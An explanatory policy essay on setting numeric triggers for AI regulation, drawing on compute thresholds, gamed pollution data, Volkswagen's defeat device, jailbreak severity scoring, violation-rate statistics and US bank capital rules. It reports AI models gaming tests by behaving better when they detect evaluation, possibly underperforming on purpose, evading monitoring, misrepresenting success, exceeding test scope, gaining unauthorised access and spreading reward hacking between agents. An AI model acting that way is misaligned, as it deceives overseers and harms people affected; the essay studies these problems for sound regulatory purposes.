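The government raised the limit more than 400-fold in nine years, but the rule still failed. By the late 1990s, engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone who could buy enough unrestricted machines could exceed any limit the government chose. Even so, the MTOPS rule stayed in force until 2006.

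Raising the limit accounted for faster chips, but no limit on single machines could cover clusters. AI thresholds face a similar pair of problems. As computing gets cheaper, more companies with fairly harmless models will cross a fixed line, while better training methods let dangerous models stay below it. According to the LawAI article, any compute threshold will probably become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive soon after it takes effect.

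The article recommends stating a threshold's purpose in the law itself, regularly reviewing whether the threshold still serves that purpose, and letting an agency change it quickly. It acknowledges that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, but they can act quickly when they want to. In October 2023, after Nvidia had redesigned its AI chips to comply with US export rules, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, and the changes took effect within a week. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

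### How people game a number

The supercomputer limit became obsolete without anyone having to cheat. People also have a reason to manipulate a number once a penalty or a promotion depends on it. This is known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The evidence for this is unusually good in air pollution, because researchers can compare official readings with satellite data.

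In the United States, counties with too much particulate pollution (fine dust and soot) face costly restrictions. Many monitoring sites measure it only every sixth day, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The air around these sites contained 1.6 percent less particulate pollution on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent where a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero where the air had recently been good.

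The gap is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a site stopped monitoring. Local governments may have helped to create the gap. On monitored days, officials across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Measuring every day would have cost about $41,000 per site per year instead of $21,000.

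Evidence from China suggests that officials altered pollution reports rather than reducing pollution. The government called a day a "blue sky" day if a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2003, a city needed blue sky days at least 80 percent of the time to qualify for a national award, and local officials reported the readings themselves. In *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2013) examined reports from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. They counted 1,005 days with an index of exactly 100 and only 509 with an index of 101.

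Some of that drop could have come from the formula that turns pollution into index points, but Chen and colleagues still found a break when they converted the index back into particulate levels, and the break at 100 more than doubled in size after the 2003 target. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) also found suspicious particulate readings at the cutoff in about half of the cities it tested. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that officials manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* reports that in Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the cutoff and none just over it.

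Chen and colleagues found that the index still rose and fell with satellite readings of pollution, and that visibility tended to be worse when the index was higher. A gamed measurement can remain useful for following general trends but be least reliable right at the threshold, where accuracy matters most for a fixed trigger.

China later made cheating harder by sending readings straight to the central government. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities around the day each city switched over. Reported particulate levels jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 percent of the average after the change. The instruments for particulates had stayed the same and satellites showed no jump, so the air had probably been that dirty all along. The researchers could assess 74 cities separately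 and found clear underreporting in 33 of them.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they didn't reflect emissions in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

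An AI regulator could expect similar behaviour. If it takes a model off the market for answering more than 1 percent of a set of weapons requests, developers will have a reason to train the model until it scores 0.9 percent, perhaps on those very requests. The regulator would also struggle to prove that they had done this. Chen and colleagues had more than 126,000 daily reports in which to find a cluster at the cutoff, whereas the large AI developers together release perhaps a few dozen important models a year.

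Keeping the exact questions secret and changing them often would help. This would make the rule slightly less predictable, but a developer could still know the subject of the test and the score it must not exceed. Surprise tests on the model customers use would also stop a developer from preparing a special version for the examiner.

### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations can detect gains from efficient training that are not reflected in compute, and gains from reinforcement learning that are not reflected in loss. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how its members, the large AI developers, run these evaluations. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of important steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. If 10 percent succeed without it and 25 percent with it (invented figures), the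 model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. A developer can run the test before release and compare the result with a threshold in its published safety framework.

This comes much closer to the harm than compute does, although a model that could help a novice may still refuse to, and real attackers face obstacles that a simulation leaves out. It is also harder to check. An outsider needs access to the model, often without its usual safeguards, and needs to know which tools it had and how the developer prompted it, because poor prompting can make a capable model look weak.

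*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR, the outside evaluator, had a high degree of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which may be enough for a public report but would not be enough for a company contesting a suspension in court. A regulator would need the right to see the full evidence and to show it to a judge in private.

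Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. This should improve the checking, provided the evaluators don't come to depend on the company. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a Chinese study, shows the danger of such dependence. Some firms that operated pollution monitors also won contracts from the cities they were monitoring, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time the firms and cities signed them. The government had assigned the firms to cities without regard to local conditions, so the cities had not chosen friendly monitors to begin with.

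Another problem is that frontier models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, as work in 2025 and 2026 showed. They sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested, and sometimes behave better when they detect a test. As with Volkswagen's cars, the test results can then look better than ordinary behaviour, even if nobody intended this. A model can learn the difference in training because tests tend to have tidy instructions, invented companies and convenient opportunities to misbehave. Researchers have tried to solve this by making tests more realistic and by studying models' internal workings, but neither method reliably removes the problem.

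A model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as how often a model breaks rules in trial runs, but a model could also hold back on a test of ability. A bad result is therefore usually stronger evidence than a good one, though it isn't conclusive, since a model may misbehave because it treats an artificial scenario as fiction. Still, a regulator has better grounds for restricting a model that fails a test than for declaring one safe because it passed.

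Tests also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, explains that the large developers justify their releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below some dangerous level. A test can show this only while the model still fails a good part of it. Once every new model scores close to 100 percent, the test can't distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet, but a regulator can't easily set a pass mark for those.

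After 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them. If a law names a particular test, that test will probably need replacing within a year or two, so the legislature should decide in advance who may choose the replacement.

### Severity scores for safeguard failures

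Capability tests measure what a model can do, but safeguards that block dangerous requests also protect the public. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. Some jailbreaks produce a mildly rude answer and others could help someone attack a hospital's computers, so a count of them would be of little use. In 2026, after a dispute with the US government over its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

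Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
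- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of it. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score zero.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open problem.

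This is a sensible way to combine a number with judgement, because the fixed minimum stops a company from arguing a bad result down at the end. But people also use judgement when they score the axes, and the minimum doesn't protect against that. Capability gain matters most, since a zero on that axis ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0 whatever its other features. A developer facing a suspension at CJS-3 would have a strong incentive to argue that attackers could already do the same thing with other tools. An independent panel should therefore do the scoring if a law ever attaches a penalty to the scale. For now, Anthropic offers the scale as a common language for companies and governments.

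The scale handles technological change better than compute does, because it measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour today would add no capability and would rate CJS-0.

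The moving baseline has a drawback when several companies release strong models at once. If one of them publishes a model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a competitor's model may reasonably score lower, because it adds less to what attackers can already do. A trigger tied to these scores would then fire less often even though the total danger had risen. Companies would also struggle to predict their own ratings, which would depend partly on what their competitors did.

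### Counts of reported incidents

An incident count is the measurement most directly connected to harm, because it records things that have gone wrong. It could work reasonably well for frequent, limited harms, such as a medical chatbot giving wrong doses. For a catastrophe that kills dozens of people, even the first report comes too late. A count of zero is also weak evidence of safety if the accident would happen only once in ten years.

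The raw number of incidents can mislead even for common harms. Suppose one company reports ten incidents among 100 million users, and another reports three among 5 million. The first has more incidents but a lower rate, 0.1 per million users compared with 0.6. Rates are fairer, but they still make a company that searches hard for problems look worse than one that doesn't.

Attaching a penalty to the count makes this worse. If a third report leads to suspension, a company that has already filed two has a reason to decide that the next event doesn't qualify. In American pollution monitoring, too, local agencies run the monitors whose readings can count against their own area. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that seemed to shut down strategically. It also assessed ways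 to discourage this, such as satellite data and statistical estimates that fill in the missing readings.

An AI regulator could look for missing reports by comparing a company's filings with user complaints, hospital records or outside researchers' findings. It could also require developers to send certain logs automatically, as China did with its pollution readings. But Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. Many countries punish drivers who refuse a breath test so that refusing is no better than failing. A law on AI incidents could similarly make the penalty for hiding an incident heavier than the consequence of reporting it.

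## Setting the number: false alarms, missed cases and sample size

Even a good measurement varies from one test to the next, because testers can try a model on only a sample of tasks. By chance, some safe systems will fail the test and some unsafe ones will pass. How often this happens depends on the trigger and the number of tasks, and a regulator can calculate it before writing the rule.

Take an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as fixing software. Suppose that a regulator can tolerate a serious violation, such as deleting a customer's files without permission, in 1 percent of runs, but considers 3 percent unacceptable. The regulator runs the agent 500 times and suspends it if it commits 10 or more violations. (These figures are invented, like the costs and shares that go with them below.)

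### How often luck decides the result

A safe system, with a rate of 1 percent, commits an average of 5 violations in 500 runs. An unsafe one, with a rate of 3 percent, commits an average of 15. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count around such an average. It works well when there are many runs, a violation is unlikely in any one of them, and the runs don't affect each other. If the average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* violations is

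*e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!*

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k!* means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *k*. For the safe system *m* is 5, so the probability of exactly 10 violations is 1.8 percent. Adding the probabilities of 11, 12 and every higher count gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent. For the unsafe system *m* is 15, and the probabilities of 0 to 9 violations add up to a missed-case rate of 7.0 percent. The exact (binomial) calculation gives 3.1 and 6.7 percent, so the approximation does little harm here.

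| Runs | Violations that trip the trigger | Safe system trips it | Unsafe system escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 8.0% | 42% |
| 500 | 8 | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 10 | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| 500 | 12 | 0.5% | 18.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

If the number of runs stays at 500, moving the trigger reduces either false alarms or missed cases but increases the other. Only a test with more runs reduces both. The 100-run test is close to useless as a safety check because an unsafe system passes it 42 percent of the time.

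A small test can still show that a system exceeds a limit on violations if it does so by a wide margin. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A system with a 3 percent violation rate would do that badly less than once in 100,000 such tests. However, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the result is weak evidence about a model with those safeguards on.

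Systems between the two rates are harder to judge. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2 percent. An agent with a 2 percent rate would average 10 violations in 500 runs and trip the trigger 54 percent of the time, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on luck. If the regulator counted both behaviours, the combined rate would be between about 2 percent, if they always occurred in the same sessions, and about 4 percent, if they never did.

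The definition of a violation can matter more than the trigger. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's model Astra that a test would measure "your ability" to play chess. Astra used a separate chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. A regulator counting undisclosed help as cheating would have recorded a rate of 100 percent under the first wording and zero under the second.

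### Testing every month

A 3.2 percent false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the regulator repeats the test every month, a safe system has a 96.8 percent chance of passing each time and a 68 percent chance of passing all twelve (0.968 to the twelfth power), which leaves about a 32 percent chance of at least one wrongful suspension in a year.

The regulator could immediately retest any system that fails, using 500 runs, and suspend it only if it fails again. The chance of a false alarm in a year then drops to about 1.2 percent, but an unsafe system avoids suspension at each monthly check 13.5 percent of the time instead of 7 percent. That may be acceptable, because the system faces another check a month later and would avoid suspension twice in a row less than 2 percent of the time. A month's delay might be tolerable if the harm is deleted files, but probably not if it is help with a nerve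 agent.

### How likely a system that fails is to be unsafe

The share of systems tripping the trigger that are unsafe depends on how common unsafe systems are, as well as on the false-alarm rate. Suppose that the regulator tests 1,000 systems and 10 percent of them are unsafe. The trigger is tripped by 93 of the 100 unsafe systems and, at a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent, by about 29 of the 900 safe ones. A system that trips it is therefore unsafe with a probability of 93 in 122, or about 76 percent, rather than the 96.8 percent that a reader might infer from the false-alarm rate. If only 1 percent of systems were unsafe, the probability would be about 23 percent.

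So nearly a quarter of the suspended systems in the example are safe, and an official could usefully look for them. The exact count is a good place to start. Each extra violation is three times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one, so it triples the odds of danger:

| Violations in 500 runs | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 11 | 47% |
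| 12 | 73% |
| 15 | 99% |

A system that has only just tripped the trigger is probably safe. The 76 percent is an average that includes many systems with 13 or more violations, which are almost certainly unsafe. Officials should therefore spend their time on systems with counts near the trigger and let the trigger decide the rest. The percentages are less precise than they look, because officials would still have to guess what share of systems were unsafe to begin with, and real violation rates take more than two values.

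### Weighing the two mistakes

How certain should an official be before suspending a system? The answer depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *F* the cost of suspending a safe system and *M* the cost of leaving a dangerous one in use. Suspension has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if the system is safe. Leaving the system in use has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Suspension is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

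*Suspend when p > F ÷ (F + M)*

If a false alarm costs $50 million and a missed case $950 million, the official should suspend any system with more than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. This calculation is a general form of Clermont's comparison for emergency court orders. At these costs, one missed case outweighs many needless suspensions, so it makes sense to suspend systems with a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, even though this can feel wrong because most of them would turn out to be safe.

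The rule also shows that a trigger of 10 is slightly too high. The probability of danger is 3 percent at 8 violations and 9 percent at 9, which is above the 5 percent threshold. Lowering the trigger to 9 cuts the expected cost of mistakes from about $8.1 million to $6.6 million per system tested.

The best trigger depends little on the cost estimates, which are the weakest part of any such calculation. If a false alarm cost $500 million instead of $50 million, perhaps because hospitals depended on the system, the official would need a probability of 34 percent before acting. The best trigger would rise only from 9 to 11, because each violation changes the odds so much. A regulator can therefore set a reasonable number without knowing the costs precisely, at least for harms common enough to show up in 500 runs.

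With the original costs, going from 500 runs with a trigger at 9 to 1,000 runs with a trigger at 20 lowers the expected cost of mistakes to about $2.2 million. The 500 extra runs are worth paying for if each costs less than about $8,800.

An untested system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, which is above the 5 percent line, so the rule favours keeping it off the market until it passes. Passing the 500-run test with the trigger at 10 lowers the probability to 0.8 percent. But a system that fails the first test and passes a second still has a 19 percent chance of being unsafe, because the first result still counts. Given the harm assumed here from false alarms and missed cases, it would be a mistake to let the system back after one good retest, as the monthly scheme above does. That scheme makes sense only where false alarms do more harm or missed cases do less.

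### Missed violations and runs that affect each other

The regulator may miss some violations, though we have so far assumed that it notices them all. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and warned that its figures were lower bounds because the monitor might miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gave a similar warning about its own counts, although people had checked each case of successful cheating that it reported.

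Suppose a monitor misses 30 percent of violations. It then records an average of 10.5 violations by the unsafe system instead of 15, and the system's chance of staying below a trigger of 10 rises from 7 percent to 40 percent. If the regulator knows how much the monitor misses, it can lower the trigger to 7, which gives a false-alarm rate of 6.5 percent and a missed-case rate of 10 percent. Both rates are worse than a perfect monitor would allow, so checking a sample of runs by hand is a sensible expense.

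In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated or tried to in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4 percent), according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). If the runs were independent, a test of about this size is enough to show that both models were clearly above a 5 percent line, which would correspond to about 24 cases. But the gap between the two models could easily be due to chance. A trigger at 13 percent would have led to the suspension of GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5, without good evidence that their underlying rates differed.

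The Poisson calculation also fails when one run influences another, which can happen when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, seeing a teammate's cheat was enough to spread the behaviour. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

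Violations then come in groups. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each group has five. The safe system still averages 5 violations in 500 runs, but that is now an average of one group, and two groups trip the trigger. The false-alarm rate rises from 3.2 percent to 26 percent, and the missed-case rate from 7 percent to 20 percent. A regulator should therefore keep test runs separate, or count each connected group as a single observation. Separate runs, however, would miss the spread of cheating between agents that customers use in teams.

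### Disasters too rare to test for

For rare events the difficulty is the number of runs. If a disaster has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is about *e^(−np)*. This falls to 5 percent when *n* × *p* is about 3. A clean record over *n* runs therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 500 clean runs the true rate could still be 0.6 percent. (The shortcut is too crude for very small tests. Hoang's five games without the chess program are compatible with a rate as high as 45 percent.)

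To show that the disaster rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million runs without a disaster. If one occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total. Even one in a million may be far too high for a popular product, since customers who start ten million runs a day would see about ten disasters a day at that rate.

Companies have millions of records, but it isn't obvious which ones to count. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million records of many kinds found the same four cases and nothing else as serious, a rate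 of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of those records came from situations with much less opportunity for a break-in. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after an error left the models connected to the internet.

A regulator worried about a rare disaster can count a more common event that might lead to one. Suppose an agent tries to get past a security barrier in one run in 1,000, and one attempt in 1,000 ends in disaster. About 3,000 runs without an attempt would be enough to show that attempts are rarer than one in 1,000. But until disasters have happened, the regulator would have to rely mostly on expert judgement to estimate the share of attempts that end in disaster. A fixed trigger is therefore practical for attempts but not for the disaster rate itself.

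### A 5 percent line applied to real models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

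Suppose a regulator suspends any model that scores above 5 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8 percent) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 percent) would stay in use. The regulator would suspend Gemini 4 Neon (8.0 percent), Claude Opus 5 (14.1 percent), Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent).

The certainty of a measured cheating rate depends on the number of runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. The total was probably higher, because in exactly 125 runs each case of cheating would add 0.8 percentage points, and no whole number of cases gives 4.1 percent. Faisal also quotes a margin of error of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent. About 140 independent runs would give a margin that wide (if it is the usual 95 percent interval), so 125 is a reasonable basis for a rough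 calculation. In 125 runs, a model with a true rate of exactly 5 percent would cheat 6.25 times on average.

| Model | Score | Approximate cases in 125 runs | Result at a 5% line | Chance that a true 5% model scores this far from the line, or further, on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 | Stays in use | 1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 5 | Stays in use | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10 | Suspended | 10% |

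Astra is very probably below the line. Fable's score is hardly evidence either way. Distinguishing a rate of 4.1 percent from 5 percent with the usual confidence would take roughly 1,900 independent runs. Neon is probably above the line, but a company contesting a suspension could fairly point out that a model right on the line would do this badly one time in ten. With 500 independent runs and the same score, that chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. A company could not fairly make the same argument about the models that scored 14 percent or more.

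An average over scenarios can also obscure whether a model cheats in all of them or only a few. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated 4 percent of the time in every scenario. Restricting one kind of task might be enough for the first model, but no narrow restriction would fix the second. Gray Swan's scenarios are not a random sample of what customers ask agents to do, so a score of 4 percent doesn't mean that a customer's agent will cheat in 4 percent of its work.

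## Deciding whether the trigger should be mandatory: the record of bank capital rules

Even a well-chosen number has little effect if officials can ignore it. The calculations above assumed that the regulator acts whenever a system trips the trigger, but a legislature has to decide whether to require this or let the regulator wait. The United States has tried both approaches in bank regulation. In the 1980s regulators largely decided when to act against a failing bank. Congress limited that discretion in 1991, and the 2008 financial crisis was the first severe test of the new rules.

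### Why regulators kept failing institutions open

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. If a bank has $100 million in loans and other assets and owes $92 million, mostly to depositors, its capital is $8 million. Losses on bad loans reduce the capital first, so the owners lose money before the depositors do. Once the capital is gone, a federal insurance fund has to cover the shortfall for insured depositors.

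During the 1980s many American savings institutions, which mainly made home loans, used up their capital but stayed open. Their regulators practised forbearance, meaning they knew a firm was in trouble but chose not to act, or to act late. They had some excuse. *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a chapter in a 1997 history of the crisis by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), notes that they lacked the money to close insolvent institutions and that Congress had ordered several forbearance programmes.

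Delay was dangerous because the owners of an insolvent institution have little left to lose. Suppose that one has assets of $95 million and insured deposits of $100 million, so closing it today would cost the insurance fund $5 million. If it stays open, the owners can make a risky investment with an even chance of gaining $15 million or losing $25 million. They end up with $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the bet is worth $5 million to them on average. The fund loses either nothing or $30 million, an average of $15 million. (The figures are invented.)

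From 1980 to 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings institutions closed or received financial help, at a total cost of $197.6 billion. That count appears in *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a joint report by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, studied 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), in about half of these cases the regulatory process neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of its trouble. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO thought they should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases. When the regulators used their toughest powers, the bank's condition typically improved.

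### The commitment problem

Even a diligent, honest regulator can fall into forbearance. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that officials who choose the best action at each moment can end up with a worse result than officials bound by a rule. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, the government's best remaining choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

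The same reasoning applies to banks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that closing a failing bank costs the public $10 million, while giving it another year costs $8 million on average. A conscientious regulator will wait, saving $2 million each time. But banks that expect the regulator to wait take more risks. If two banks a year get into trouble under a strict regulator and five under a patient one, the strict regulator's approach costs the public $20 million a year and the patient one's costs $40 million. The regulator does best by promising to close every failing bank, but banks have reason to doubt the promise because breaking it saves money in each case. A law that requires closure makes the promise believable.

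Officials may also have selfish reasons to wait. The economist Edward Kane argued that supervisors put off closing banks because a failure makes their supervision look bad.

An AI regulator could face the same temptation. Suppose it has promised to suspend any model that fails a safety test, and the model that fails handles records for hundreds of hospitals. Suspension would do immediate, visible damage, while the harm from the model might never happen. A developer could therefore make suspension less likely by gaining more customers. A company that has promised to suspend its own model has an even stronger reason to reconsider, since it would also lose revenue.

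### How prompt corrective action works

In 1991 GAO proposed a series of "tripwires" that would force regulators to act. The first would require action against unsafe practices before a bank's capital fell. Regulators objected that they needed discretion to consider each bank's circumstances, and that nobody could put a number on the quality of a bank's management.

Congress passed a law later that year. Section 38, known as prompt corrective action, sets consequences for low capital, and Section 39 covers other matters, including management, loan quality and earnings. Congress at first required numerical standards for loan quality and earnings too, but it dropped that requirement in 1994 after complaints about the burden on banks. The regulators then issued the Section 39 standards as guidelines, so the early tripwires became largely discretionary and only the capital triggers remained mandatory.

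The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, sorts banks into five tiers:

| Tier | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
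| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three columns compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so that a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. They differ in how strictly they define capital, and common equity is the strictest. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with total assets, without any weighting. A bank must meet all four ratios to reach one of the top two tiers, but missing a single one is enough to put it in a lower tier. A bank with a comfortable 9 percent of total capital and a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent is therefore undercapitalised. (In 2008 the tier 1 requirements were lower and the common equity ratio did not yet exist.)

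The consequences become more severe from tier to tier:

- **Adequately capitalised.** The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, large sums that middlemen move around in search of high interest.
- **Undercapitalised.** The bank may not pay dividends. It has to limit its growth and needs approval to buy other firms, open branches or start new lines of business. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any company that controls the bank must guarantee that it will follow the plan.
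- **Significantly undercapitalised.** The bank may not raise senior executives' pay or give them bonuses without permission. The regulator must also choose at least one measure from a list that includes replacing the managers. The law presumes that it will at least make the bank raise new capital, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies and limit the interest it pays on deposits, unless the regulator determines that these steps would not serve the law's purpose.
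- **Critically undercapitalised.** Within 90 days the regulator must put the bank into the hands of a receiver, who winds it up, or a conservator, who runs it. It can take some other action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would work better.

An exception to the 90-day deadline lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. After about 270 days, a bank that is still critically undercapitalised can stay open only if it has a positive net worth, is following its plan, is profitable or moving steadily towards profit, and is reducing the share of its loans that are bad. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that they don't expect it to fail.

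The first restrictions on an undercapitalised bank come closest to a fixed trigger, because they take effect by law without an official's decision. The deadline for closing a bank is a fixed trigger with a narrow exception. Between these two points, the law mostly requires the regulator to act but lets it choose how.

Regulators also have discretion to move a bank one tier below the one its capital puts it in if it engages in unsafe practices, although not into the lowest tier. The bank normally gets 14 days to respond and can ask for a hearing, which must start within 30 days. The FDIC has up to 60 days after the record closes to decide. A contested downgrade can therefore take more than three months.

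### Prompt corrective action in the 2008 crisis

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest tiers between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Situation in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or wound up at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

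All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although Congress had wanted regulators to step in while banks could still absorb their own losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without entering the lower tiers, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

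This comparison probably leaves out some of the law's benefits. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and a bank that avoided failure in this way doesn't appear among the 569. The crisis also made it unusually hard for weak banks to raise money.

The law did change regulators' behaviour where it left them the least choice. The inspectors general found that 117 banks became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Regulators said the clear threshold helped, and state officials could cite it when pressed to keep a local bank open.

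Bank failures were still expensive even when regulators closed the banks on time. The inspectors general put the cost of 325 failures at $82.4 billion. Losses were about 25 percent of the failed institutions' assets, compared with 21 percent in 1980–94, though FDIC officials warned that the estimates for the more recent failures could still change.

### Why capital fell too late

Banks tended not to write down loans that had lost value, which would have reduced their capital, until an examiner made them. In the quarter before failure, the median bank that failed in the 2008 crisis still reported capital of 1.76 percent of its assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent in 1980–94. Judging by the banks' own books, regulators were closing them earlier than before.

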